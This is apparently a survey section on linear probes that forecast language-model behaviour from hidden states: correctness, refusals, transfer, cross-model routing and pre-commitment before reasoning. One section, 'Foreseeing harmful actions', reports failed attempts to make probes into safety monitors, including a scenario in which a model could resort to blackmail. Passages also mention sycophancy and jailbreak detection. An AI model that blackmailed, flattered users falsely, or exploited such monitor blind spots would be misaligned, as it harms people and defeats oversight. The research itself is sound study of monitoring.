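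The margin is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the highest accuracy among the four baselines. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. "Wrong" here means a confident wrong answer, which Kazei calls a confabulation.

| What is predicted | Majority class (%) | Best text baseline (%) | Probe (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
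| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong, all questions | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong, after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

The correctness probe scores 12.4 points above the majority-class baseline but only 2.4 points above the best text baseline. That 2.4-point margin is smaller than the probe's typical variation between test folds, which was 3.1 points. The best text baseline uses an annotator's judgment of each question's difficulty, which a deployed system would not have. Without that judgment, the best baseline scores 77.9 percent and the probe's margin rises to 4.5 points.

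The refusal probe predicted refusals clearly better than the prompt text did. All the refusals were on post-cutoff questions, so a date could explain part of the 7.4-point margin, but the margin was even larger among those questions alone.

The contrast between refusal and correctness depends on the grader, so it is less secure than the table suggests. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. Google's Gemini regraded all 784 answers with web search and was stricter overall, but its labels matched 87 percent of the originals. With Gemini's labels, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, and the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Kazei repeated only the TF-IDF comparison with these labels, so it is unclear how much of the larger correctness margin the difficulty label would explain.

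### Why refusal should be easier to detect than correctness

Kazei argues that a refusal is the model's own act. The state at the end of the prompt is part of the computation that produces the refusal, so it must contain information about it. Whether an answer is correct, however, depends on whether it matches the facts, and the model need not represent that at all. For example, Qwen3-1.7B answered that Theodore Roosevelt, rather than William Howard Taft, was US president from 1909 to 1913, and gave the answer's tokens an average probability of about 0.95. The computation behind this wrong answer need not differ in kind from the one behind a right answer.

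Strictly, the argument guarantees information only about the first token. This fits the results for Qwen3-1.7B, whose refusals nearly all begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei converted the probe's direction into scores for the model's vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring entries were all versions of "as", so the probe was largely detecting the word the model was about to write.

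A system could get the first word of a response directly from the model's output probabilities, which Kazei's baselines do not use. Kazei's steering experiments also include responses generated without steering. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers, the first token was a typical refusal opening in all of the refusals and 10 percent of the wrong answers. Over all questions, the probe caught 83 percent of refusals and flagged 8 percent of wrong answers as refusals. The samples are too small for a firm comparison, but checking the first token might work at least as well as the probe on this model.

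The first token was much less informative in the other two models. In Gemma 2 2B, 53 percent of sampled refusals and 13 percent of wrong answers started with a refusal opening, so a probe has more to add. In Llama 3.2 3B, all 15 sampled refusals started with one, but so did all 12 wrong answers, because the model would begin with a phrase such as "I'm not aware of" and then answer anyway.

The refusal probe beat the best text baseline by 16.3 points for Gemma but only 2.2 for Llama. Llama refused 97.5 percent of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, so always predicting a refusal was right 91.9 percent of the time, and TF-IDF reached 93.6 percent. That left the probe little room to improve. The three probes are closer when measured by the share of the best baseline's errors they removed, which was about a third for Llama, about two fifths for Qwen and half for Gemma.

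For predicting correctness, the margins on ConfabQA were 1.7 to 2.4 points for all three models. But when Kazei trained new probes on two other question sets, the Llama probes beat the best text baseline by 21 to 25 points, while the Qwen3-1.7B probes beat it by only 4 to 10. A result from one small model therefore isn't enough to determine how much hidden states add in general.

### Removing the effect of prompt length

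Another way to deal with a confound is to remove it from the hidden state before training the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* did this for prompt length, using a technique called residualization. For each of the 2,560 coordinates of the hidden state, it had three steps:

1. On the training tasks, fit a straight line that predicts coordinate h_j from the number of tokens L in the prompt: h_j ≈ a_j + b_j L.
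2. For every task, in training and test sets alike, subtract the line's prediction: r_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j L).
3. Train and test the probe on the remainders r_j.

If the line for one coordinate has a = 0.5 and b = 0.002, it predicts 1.7 for a prompt of 600 tokens. If the actual value is 2.0, the probe receives the difference, 0.3. The study refitted the lines for each of its 50 random splits without using the test tasks.

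The probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. Logistic regression on length alone reached 0.657, and three more flexible models using only length did no better. The probe therefore uses much more than length.

Residualization can remove too little or too much. It removes only linear effects, so if a coordinate jumps when prompts exceed 800 tokens, some of that jump remains. And if harder tasks have longer descriptions, removing the effect of length will also remove part of the signal from a coordinate that represents difficulty.

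The larger problem is that length is the study's only text baseline. LiveCodeBench labels each task as easy, medium or hard, and the study did not test how well those labels predict success. If the three groups were equally large and the model solved 85 percent of the easy tasks, 30 percent of the medium ones and 5 percent of the hard ones, which matches its overall rate of 40 percent, the difficulty label alone would have an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as the probe's. The study also omits word counts, text embeddings and the model's own output probabilities. Omitting word counts matters because Lugoloobi and colleagues found that they predicted two coding models' success on the same benchmark almost as well as hidden states did.

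The study's confidence interval of ±0.008 is also too narrow for comparisons with other baselines, because it describes how the average varies over random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of tasks, a standard formula for the sampling error of an AUROC gives about ±0.035, using the study's 178 solved and 266 unsolved tasks. The gap between the probe and length is much larger than ±0.035, but a gap between the probe and a difficulty label might not be.

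### Requests with misleading wording

If a probe relies on surface cues, it should fail when the cues point the wrong way. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structured but Silent*, using requests that an AI agent might receive. They trained probes on the prompt-final state of 1,600 requests to predict whether each request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks the agent to change something, such as making a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three parts were right, so guessing gives 12.5 percent accuracy.

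The baselines for the probes were word counts, a combination of word and character fragments, and E5, a model that turns text into vectors. A separate set of 220 requests had misleading wording. One describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests the agent has to look up live inventory, but the answer is in the request.

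| Test set | Probes on four models (%) | Word counts (%) | Word and character fragments (%) | E5 embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests | 92.5–94.8 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| 220 misleading requests | 58.2–62.3 | 38.6 | 35.9 | 37.3 |

The probes beat the best baseline by 7–9 points on ordinary requests and by 20–24 points on misleading ones, so they captured something that the baselines missed. But their own scores were more than 30 points lower on the misleading requests, which suggests that they rely partly on surface cues.

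This is evidence about how well the models represent a request's meaning, not about how well their behavior can be forecast. A careful reader could assign all the labels from the request alone, and Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models would choose the right tools. A probe can beat E5 just because a language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters represents text better than a much smaller encoder. When asked to classify the requests directly, the models got only 54 to 69 percent right on the ordinary set, but that comparison favors the probes, which had 1,600 labeled examples while the models' prompt contained four.

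### What the output probabilities already contain

A system can use the model's output probabilities without training a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show why a model's answer alone is too weak a baseline. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. Linear probes on its hidden states distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

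Most of the information the probe found was also in the model's output scores, even though its answers did not show it. The difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. The model favored "yes" so heavily that it never answered "no", but moving the cutoff between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The probe's AUROC was about 0.08 higher than that of the output scores, and for the 8-billion-parameter model the gain was less than 0.01.

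Villuri and colleagues use the same comparison to diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance. If the output scores rank the cases well, only the cutoff is wrong. If the probe does well and the output scores don't, the information is present internally but doesn't reach the output. If both do badly, a linear probe has nothing to recover. On a task that required the model to track an ant's position over many moves, the output scores had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no signal to find.

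Output probabilities are much less useful when a model reasons before it answers. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that after eight tokens of reasoning, next-token entropy and length together predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, while a hidden-state probe scored more than 0.21 higher. This is plausible because entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, and a model can be unsure whether to begin with "Okay" or "First" without being unsure about the answer.

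Even the probabilities of a complete short answer can be a weak predictor of whether it is correct. In Kazei's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the others, with heavy overlap between the two groups. Refusals also had high probabilities, so a low probability would not have identified them.

### Reading a result as a margin

The most useful summary of a probe's performance is its margin over the strongest baseline:

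margin = probe's score − best baseline's score

The probe's and the baseline's scores should come from the same test prompts and labels, and the difference between them needs its own uncertainty interval. Which baselines to include depends on the claim. To show that a product would benefit from reading hidden states, a probe has to predict better than the output probabilities, which the model computes anyway. To show that the signal is specific to one model, the probe has to predict better than a probe on another model's hidden states, as in the experiments by Ashuach and colleagues.

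*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The researchers wrote physics problems in groups of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about an object's kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B answered that question correctly with all four floor areas, but the probability it gave the correct answer fell by a factor of 2.8 between the first version and the last. The researchers called a group sensitive if an irrelevant change lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65.

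Probes were trained to predict which groups were sensitive from the hidden state at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions. On 135 groups, 70 of them sensitive, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.727, which is 0.033 lower. The probe had a larger advantage over a TF-IDF classifier, which scored 0.651, and a language model acting as a judge, which scored 0.480.

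To measure the uncertainty of that margin, Mishra and colleagues used a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 135 groups at random from the 135, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the AUROC of the probe and of the entropy baseline on this sample, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

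Scoring both predictors on the same sample matters because a sample with many easy groups raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect. The interval for the difference (probe minus entropy) ran from −0.074 to +0.141, which is consistent with a clear advantage for the probe, no difference, or a modest advantage for entropy.

Adding the hidden states to a model that combined nine other measurements, including entropy and prompt length, raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain ran from −0.001 to +0.137, which barely includes zero. Whether entropy or the probe is the better single predictor also depends on how a system would use them. With cutoffs that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the stable groups, entropy caught 36 percent of the sensitive groups and the probe caught 29 percent.

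The interval also does not correct for picking the best of 28 layers. When Kazei shuffled the labels, the best layer still beat a TF-IDF baseline by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in one run out of 20. A margin of about one point on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that the hidden state adds anything.

Many of these comparisons are inconclusive because the test sets are small. The interval in the physics study extends about 0.11 to either side of its center, and it would have to be less than a third as wide to show whether a margin of 0.033 differs from zero. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, that would take roughly 1,400 groups instead of 135.

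## Transfer to new domains and new models

A probe trained on trivia may have learned which topics the model tends to get wrong, or it may have learned to detect a general state of confidence in the model. Either would predict the model's errors well on more trivia, but only the second should still work when the questions change to Olympic medals or birth years. Researchers therefore test probes on new kinds of question without retraining them. These tests also matter in practice, because users send requests unlike those in the probe's training data.

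A probe can transfer well without measuring the model's confidence. Questions about obscure subjects are harder in most datasets, so a probe that detected only obscurity would also transfer. Transfer tests therefore need a text-only baseline too.

### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their difference-of-means probe and chose its layer on TriviaQA, then applied the probe unchanged to five other sets of questions. They built three of these from public tables, one each on the countries cities are in, the birth years of notable people, and the countries that won gold in Olympic events. The other two were the GSM8K word problems and simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?"

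They compared the probe with a text predictor trained on the same trivia questions and labels. The text predictor was a logistic regression on embeddings from an OpenAI model, which turns each question into 3,072 numbers. The table shows AUROCs for six language models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text predictor | Probe minus text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734 to 0.826 | 0.759 to 0.852 | −0.055 to +0.067 |
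| Notable people | 0.680 to 0.825 | 0.583 to 0.723 | +0.057 to +0.125 |
| Cities | 0.732 to 0.880 | 0.663 to 0.710 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
| Simple sums | 0.782 to 0.858 | 0.337 to 0.528 | +0.289 to +0.510 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586 to 0.770 | 0.568 to 0.638 | −0.036 to +0.202 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 to 0.601 | 0.558 to 0.598 | −0.074 to +0.020 |

On trivia, the text predictor beat the probe by about 0.05 for five of the six models. A more flexible text predictor, which used decision trees on the same embeddings, beat the probe for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. But the decision trees did worse than logistic regression on people, cities and medals for every model. They had apparently learned more about what makes a trivia question hard, which did not transfer to the other topics.

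The probe's lead on simple sums is partly due to the text predictor, which did worse than guessing for most models. The probe still beat guessing by 0.28 to 0.36. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, simply asking it to state its confidence as a percentage predicted its success on sums better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.835.

Results were weaker on the medal questions. The probe beat the text predictor by a large margin only for Llama 3.3 70B, and for Qwen 2.5 7B the text predictor did better. On GSM8K the probe was close to guessing for every model. Choosing the best layer separately for GSM8K raised its AUROC to 0.68 at most, and even that is inflated because the choice used the test questions.

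The hidden states do contain information about success on GSM8K, but the trivia direction doesn't capture it. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67 percent of its questions correctly, on a measure where guessing gives about 50. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also compared the directions they learned from each dataset and found that most were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were the directions for cities and people, which were closer to each other and to the trivia direction.

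Mrykhin and Malykh found even less transfer between tasks that differ more. They trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, GSM8K and multiple-choice medical questions) and tested them on the third. The ordinary linear probe's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57. Adding their trainable input vectors raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.549 to 0.625 but lowered it on GSM8K from 0.568 to 0.516.

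Transfer within mathematics looks better. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies when a reasoning model should give up on a problem, trained a small neural network to predict correctness on GSM8K and applied it to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The network did nearly as well there as one trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer in the other direction lost slightly more, but both transferred networks beat every baseline. Together, these results suggest that a correctness probe can transfer across topics within one kind of task, such as recalling a fact, but usually fails when the kind of task changes.

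### A good ranking with the wrong cutoff

A probe can rank new questions well and still classify them badly, because its scores may all shift when the topic changes. Suppose that on trivia, questions the model gets right score around +1 and questions it gets wrong score around −1, so the cutoff is 0. On questions about cities, the two groups might score around +4 and +2. The probe still ranks the questions as well as before, but every score is above 0, so it predicts a correct answer every time.

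For Ministral 8B, a probe trained on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.840 on city questions, but with the cutoff chosen on trivia its accuracy was 50.0 percent, the same as guessing. A probe trained on city questions, with its own cutoff, was 77.4 percent accurate. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, the trivia probe with its original cutoff was 52.0 percent accurate, while a probe trained on sums was 94.3 percent accurate. Moving a probe to a new domain therefore requires some graded answers from that domain to reset the cutoff, even if the probe's direction still works.

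### Why one small model's probe transfers and two others' do not

Kazei tested transfer among three sets of factual questions: ConfabQA, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity. For each model, Kazei fitted a correctness probe on each set and applied it to the other two without refitting, which gives six transfers. The margins below are the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome in the test set, in percentage points.

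| Model | Average margin on the training set's own questions | Average margin on a new set | Share of margin kept | Transfers with a positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 | +15.2 | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 | −7.0 | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 | −1.2 | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Gemma's average is negative because of two transfers to PopQA. The probe trained on ConfabQA was right on 38.3 percent of PopQA questions and the one trained on TriviaQA on 46.8 percent, while always predicting failure would have been right on 80.2 percent. Gemma's other four transfers all had positive margins, averaging 8.3 points.

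Kazei measured accuracy with the cutoff fixed on the source dataset, so the collapse may come from the cutoff. Gemma fails on most PopQA questions, so a probe that ranked the questions correctly but predicted too many right answers would produce accuracies like these. Computing AUROCs for the same transfers would show whether the ranking also failed.

Kazei suggests that Llama's signal is stronger because of how it was trained. According to the published description of Llama 3's training after pretraining, its developers tried to improve factual accuracy by finding questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly and training it to refuse them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Training a model to hedge when it doesn't know may give it a clearer internal signal of not knowing, which a probe could read on any dataset. Model size does not seem to explain the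 difference. On PopQA, the probe beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B and 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B.

The explanation is plausible but untested. Kazei notes that the comparison can't separate the training recipe from other differences between the model families, and proposes changing the recipe within one family. A company may also leave a training stage out of its report. Other results fit the explanation poorly. In the experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the trivia probe for Qwen 2.5 7B transferred to people and cities with AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.842, higher than the 0.722 and 0.732 for Llama 3.1 8B. That Llama was probably the base model, since their list of models doesn't label it as instruction-tuned. If so, its probe transferred even though the model never went through the factuality stage.

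Post-training can also make transfer worse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studied probes that classify existing text as true or false, which is a different task from forecasting. Probes trained on one ordinary kind of true and false statement worked on other ordinary kinds but failed to detect sycophancy, meaning false agreement with the user. Transfer between ordinary statements and sycophancy was substantially better in base models than in chat models.

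Refusals may explain part of why Llama's probes transfer between datasets. Kazei's probe separates correct answers from everything else, including refusals, and Llama refused 63 percent of PopQA questions and 31.5 percent of TriviaQA questions. A probe that detects upcoming refusals on one dataset would therefore do well on another. When Kazei removed the refusals, about 83 percent of Llama's margin over the text baselines remained, but that check tested each probe on the dataset it was trained on.

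The transfers to ConfabQA are also less impressive than they look. Llama's probes trained on the other two sets were about 94 percent accurate on ConfabQA, but a rule that predicted success on every question about events before Llama's training cutoff and failure on every question about later events would have been 92.6 percent accurate. Llama got 80.7 percent of the earlier questions right and only 0.2 percent of the later ones.

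### Foreseeing harmful actions

Transfer matters even more for a safety monitor, because its builders lack examples of most situations they worry about. Probes trained on nine kinds of jailbreak usually failed on a tenth kind. Predicting harmful actions by AI agents is a similar problem. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, reports three failed attempts to do so from a model's hidden states.

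One attempt used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when the researchers used it as an alarm, it stayed below its threshold in all 143 contexts they checked just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases in which the model then continued unsafe text.

In another study, Fomin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B continue the opening of an unsafe reply and trained probes on the last token of that opening. The probes identified the subject area of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best prediction of what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points above always predicting the more common outcome. When they trained a probe on one area and tested it on another, it gained nothing in five of six combinations.

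A probe that identifies a prompt's subject almost perfectly can predict the model's behavior fairly well from that alone, as with harmful requests and refusals. Suppose three subject areas are equally common, and a model continues the unsafe text 80 percent of the time in the first, 50 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. A probe that recognizes only the area would have an AUROC of 0.77. Training on a single area removes this shortcut because every prompt is from the same area, and the failed transfers suggest that the remaining signal was specific to each area.

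The last attempt used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, their hidden states were indistinguishable until the first difference, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A probe on the shared text therefore could not have predicted which version would follow. Steering along the emotion directions also looked less specific to emotion once the researchers compared it with steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

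These results cover three particular methods, and Fomin and colleagues present them as limited in scope. The results still show that a probe's perfect separation of two sets of examples is weak evidence that it will give a warning before a harmful action.

### Moving a probe to another model

The weights of a probe fitted on one model do not work on another. Hidden states often differ in length (2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Even when the lengths match, training gives each model a different arrangement of information, so the same coordinate means different things.

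The earlier two-dimensional probe subtracts the midpoint, 1, from a state's first coordinate, so it gives the state (1.6, 0.3) a score of 0.6. Another model could hold the same information with the coordinates swapped, so that its state for the same question is (0.3, 1.6). The old probe would give that state a score of −0.7 and predict an error instead of a correct answer.

| Approach | Data needed | Hidden states read | Behavior forecast |
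|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe | Graded responses from the new model | The new model's | The new model's |
| Map between models | Unlabeled text that both models process, and the old probe | The new model's | Depends on what the map preserves |
| Read one model to forecast another | Graded responses from the target model | The other model's | The target model's |

Researchers usually refit the probe for each new model. When a study reports that a method works on six models, the researchers have normally fitted six probes. Refitting requires little beyond the graded responses.

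Mapping avoids the need for new labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the same neutral text through two models and used regression to find a matrix M and an offset b that approximately turn the new model's state h_B into the old model's state h_A:

h_A ≈ M h_B + b

Substituting this into the old probe's score, w · h_A, gives

w · h_A ≈ w · (M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b

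The vector Mᵀw has one weight for each coordinate of the new model's state, so it works as a probe for that model. The last term is the same for every input and affects only the cutoff.

They tested this on instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The mapped probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probe. If a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90, which is 0.40 above guessing, a mapped probe would have between 0.82 and 0.86. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found something similar for two very small models from the same family, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Retraining the probe after the mapping nearly restored its accuracy.

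It is unclear whether mapping would work as well for forecasts. Sadeghi and Becker's probes detected whether an answer in a finished text is true and whether a review is positive. Those labels are the same for every model, but whether a question will be answered correctly depends on the model answering it. A probe transferred from Llama may therefore still reflect Llama's strengths and weaknesses.

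### Forecasting one model from another's hidden states

A forecast needs only some representation of the prompt, so the hidden states can come from a different model than the one that answers. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) uses this to forecast the behavior of closed models, whose internals outsiders can't see. In the paper's terms, the encoder processes the prompt and the target answers it. A small model's hidden states can also be used to forecast a larger model's behavior.

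For each prompt, they took the encoder's prompt-final state at a layer in the upper half of the network. They chose the layer by how well its states separated the target's successes from its failures, using a measure called Fisher separability:

J = |μ₁ − μ₀|² / (V₁ + V₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean states for prompts that the target got right and wrong, respectively, and V₁ and V₀ are the total variances of the states around those means. The predictor is a logistic regression fitted to the target's graded answers, with each state reduced to 100 numbers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice exam), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions) and LiveCodeBench (coding problems).

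For six open models, Varshney and colleagues could compare forecasts made from the target model's own hidden states with forecasts made from another model's. In the table, the other model is Qwen3.5-122B, their largest Qwen model.

| Target | AUROC from its own states | AUROC from Qwen3.5-122B's states |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.826 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.804 | 0.862 |
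| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.886 | (same model) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 0.852 |

Qwen3.5-122B's states predicted the behavior of all five other open models better than those models' own states did, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3.5-35B. The choice of encoder mattered more than whether it matched the target. Nemotron Nano's states were the worst predictor for all nine models in this group, including Nemotron Nano itself.

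Mrykhin and Malykh found a related pattern when one model judged answers that another had already written. Each model generally judged its own answers better than those of other models, but the largest model was typically the best judge of any given set of answers.

These results suggest that on such benchmarks most of the signal is about the question, not the target model. A large model probably represents the question's subject and difficulty in more detail than a small one, in a form that a linear probe can use.

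The encoders may partly represent which benchmark a question comes from. The researchers' router, described below, picked a model that answered correctly on 88.9 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions in the humanities and social sciences, but on only 44.3 percent of the HLE questions. A probe that told these two kinds of question apart would therefore have a high AUROC. When Varshney and colleagues left HLE out of training and tested on HLE alone, the average AUROC was 0.637, compared with at most 0.554 for the text-based routers. The low score could mean that the signal doesn't transfer to unfamiliar questions, or that much of the original AUROC came from recognizing the benchmark. Measuring the AUROC within HLE for a router trained on HLE would help distinguish these explanations.

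A milder shift, from training on science and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro to testing on its humanities and social science questions, lowered the share answered correctly only from 88.9 to 88.2 percent. Two text-based routers lost less, although Varshney and colleagues describe this loss as the smallest of any router. Most of the target models do well on MMLU-Pro, so even a poor choice among them often gives a correct answer.

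The router combines hidden states from several encoders in one small neural network, which estimates every target's chance of success at once. For each prompt, it picks the model with the highest score:

score = λ × (estimated chance of success) − (1 − λ) × (estimated cost, scaled from 0 to 1)

Among 11 frontier models, the best single model answered 65.4 percent of questions correctly. The router using hidden states gained 10.9 points over that model and cost 74 percent less than always using the most expensive model. A perfect router would have reached 89.3 percent, so the hidden-state router closed about 46 percent of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router. The best text-based router gained 8.3 points. In the group of nine models that included GPT-5.4, hidden states hardly helped. The hidden-state router gained 1.2 points there, and the best text-based router gained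 1.1. On more than half of those questions, all nine models succeeded, which left less to gain by choosing well.

The router must have learned which kinds of question suit which target, because difficulty alone can't explain its gain among the frontier models. If the encoder's hidden states encoded only how hard a question is for every model, the most accurate policy would be to send every question to the strongest model. The target-specific knowledge comes from the graded answers used in training and is stored in the network's weights, so the hidden states only need to encode what kind of question it is.

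A target's own states may still improve predictions when the answer depends on stored facts. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own states predicted its success better than another model's states did, but only on factual questions where the two models' results differed. This advantage remained when they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as a possible source of hidden states, which should favor the outside predictor. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. For comparison, using Qwen3.5-122B's states instead of Nemotron Nano's in the router study raised AUROC by more than 0.1 for every target in the group of nine, by 0.05 to 0.07 among the 11 frontier models, and by 0.01 to 0.03 in a group of 20 small models.

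Ashuach and colleagues also reduced questions to their names and nouns. This kept a substantial part of the predictive signal on factual questions and MATH problems, which means much of the signal there comes from how familiar the concepts are. It destroyed the signal on grade-school word problems, where the signal depends on how the problem is put together. This may be one reason a probe trained on trivia fails on GSM8K, since familiar names do little to predict whether a model will get the steps right.

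## Whether a predictable outcome is a decision already made

Even if a probe accurately forecasts a refusal before the model has written a word, the forecast alone can't establish that the model has already decided to refuse. "Already decided" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence. The pre-commitment claim is that the prompt settles the outcome and the text that follows doesn't change it. Some researchers go further and treat the reasoning that follows as a justification for an earlier decision.

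| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A probe on the prompt-final state forecasts the outcome better than chance | Forecasts on new prompts |
| Settled | Over many rollouts of one prompt, the outcome occurs almost always or almost never | Repeated sampling |
| Caused by the state | Changing only the prompt-final state changes the outcome | An intervention on that state alone |
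| Independent of the text | Different text after the prompt would lead to the same outcome | Replacing or resampling the text |

### What a forecast leaves open

Suppose a model refuses a request in 60 of 100 rollouts, and a probe labels the prompt "refuse". The label is correct when judged against the majority outcome, but the outcome isn't settled, because 40 rollouts comply. All 100 rollouts start from the same hidden state at the end of the prompt, so they differ only because of the tokens the model sampled afterward.

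A probe can have a high AUROC even when the model's response to the same prompt varies between samples. Suppose a model refuses half the prompts in a test set 60 percent of the time and the other half 40 percent of the time. A probe that separates the two halves perfectly has an AUROC of 1.0 if each prompt is labeled with its majority outcome over many rollouts, but only 0.60 if each is labeled with a single sampled response. An AUROC close to 1 on single sampled responses is possible only if almost every prompt has a refusal rate near 0 or 1.

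A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the last hidden states before generation into features. It ranked the features by how much a probe relied on them and by how much they affected the model's preference between "True" and "False". Changing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behavior, while changing features that ranked high on both lists affected both the output and the behavior. Similarly, *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could read the model's estimate of its audience's expertise, but steering along the corresponding direction had no effect on the replies.

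A predictable outcome can still depend on the text the model generates. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's tests, described below, LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 85 percent of GSM8K word problems when it reasoned in writing and 9 percent when it had to answer at once. Even if it solved a given problem in every rollout, it would usually need the written steps to do so.

Measuring whether an outcome is settled also requires complete replies. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studied a question on which a model recommends walking to a car wash without working out how the car would get there. In a first run, with replies limited to 1,024 tokens, the model was wrong in 45 to 95 percent of rollouts, depending on the condition, and reasoning seemed to help. But 31 of the 35 rollouts without a scorable answer had hit the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model was wrong in 85 to 100 percent of rollouts.

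Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes every outcome, so each outcome occurs at a rate of 0 or 1 across repeated runs, and calling one "settled" doesn't distinguish it from any other. A model that multiplies two long numbers step by step will reach the same product each time, yet it may not have done any of the arithmetic by the end of the prompt. Saying that the model has already "decided" on its answer is informative only if it means the model would give the same answer after writing different text. Testing this requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

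### Yes/no answers before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested pre-commitment in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few facts about an ordering. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers used a difference-of-means probe on the hidden state at the final colon to predict the yes/no answer the model would give after its reasoning.

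The researchers also tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. In one test they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in another with a version that GPT-5 had edited slightly to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models and the average across models for everything else.

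| Task | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | Answers changed when reasoning removed (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgments | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 | 1 | 18 |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 | 7 | 68 |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 | 24 | 36 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 | 6 | 32 |

On questions where reasoning adds almost no accuracy, the AUROC is close to 1. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models usually have an answer to such questions before they reason, and that on logical deduction they work out the answer while reasoning.

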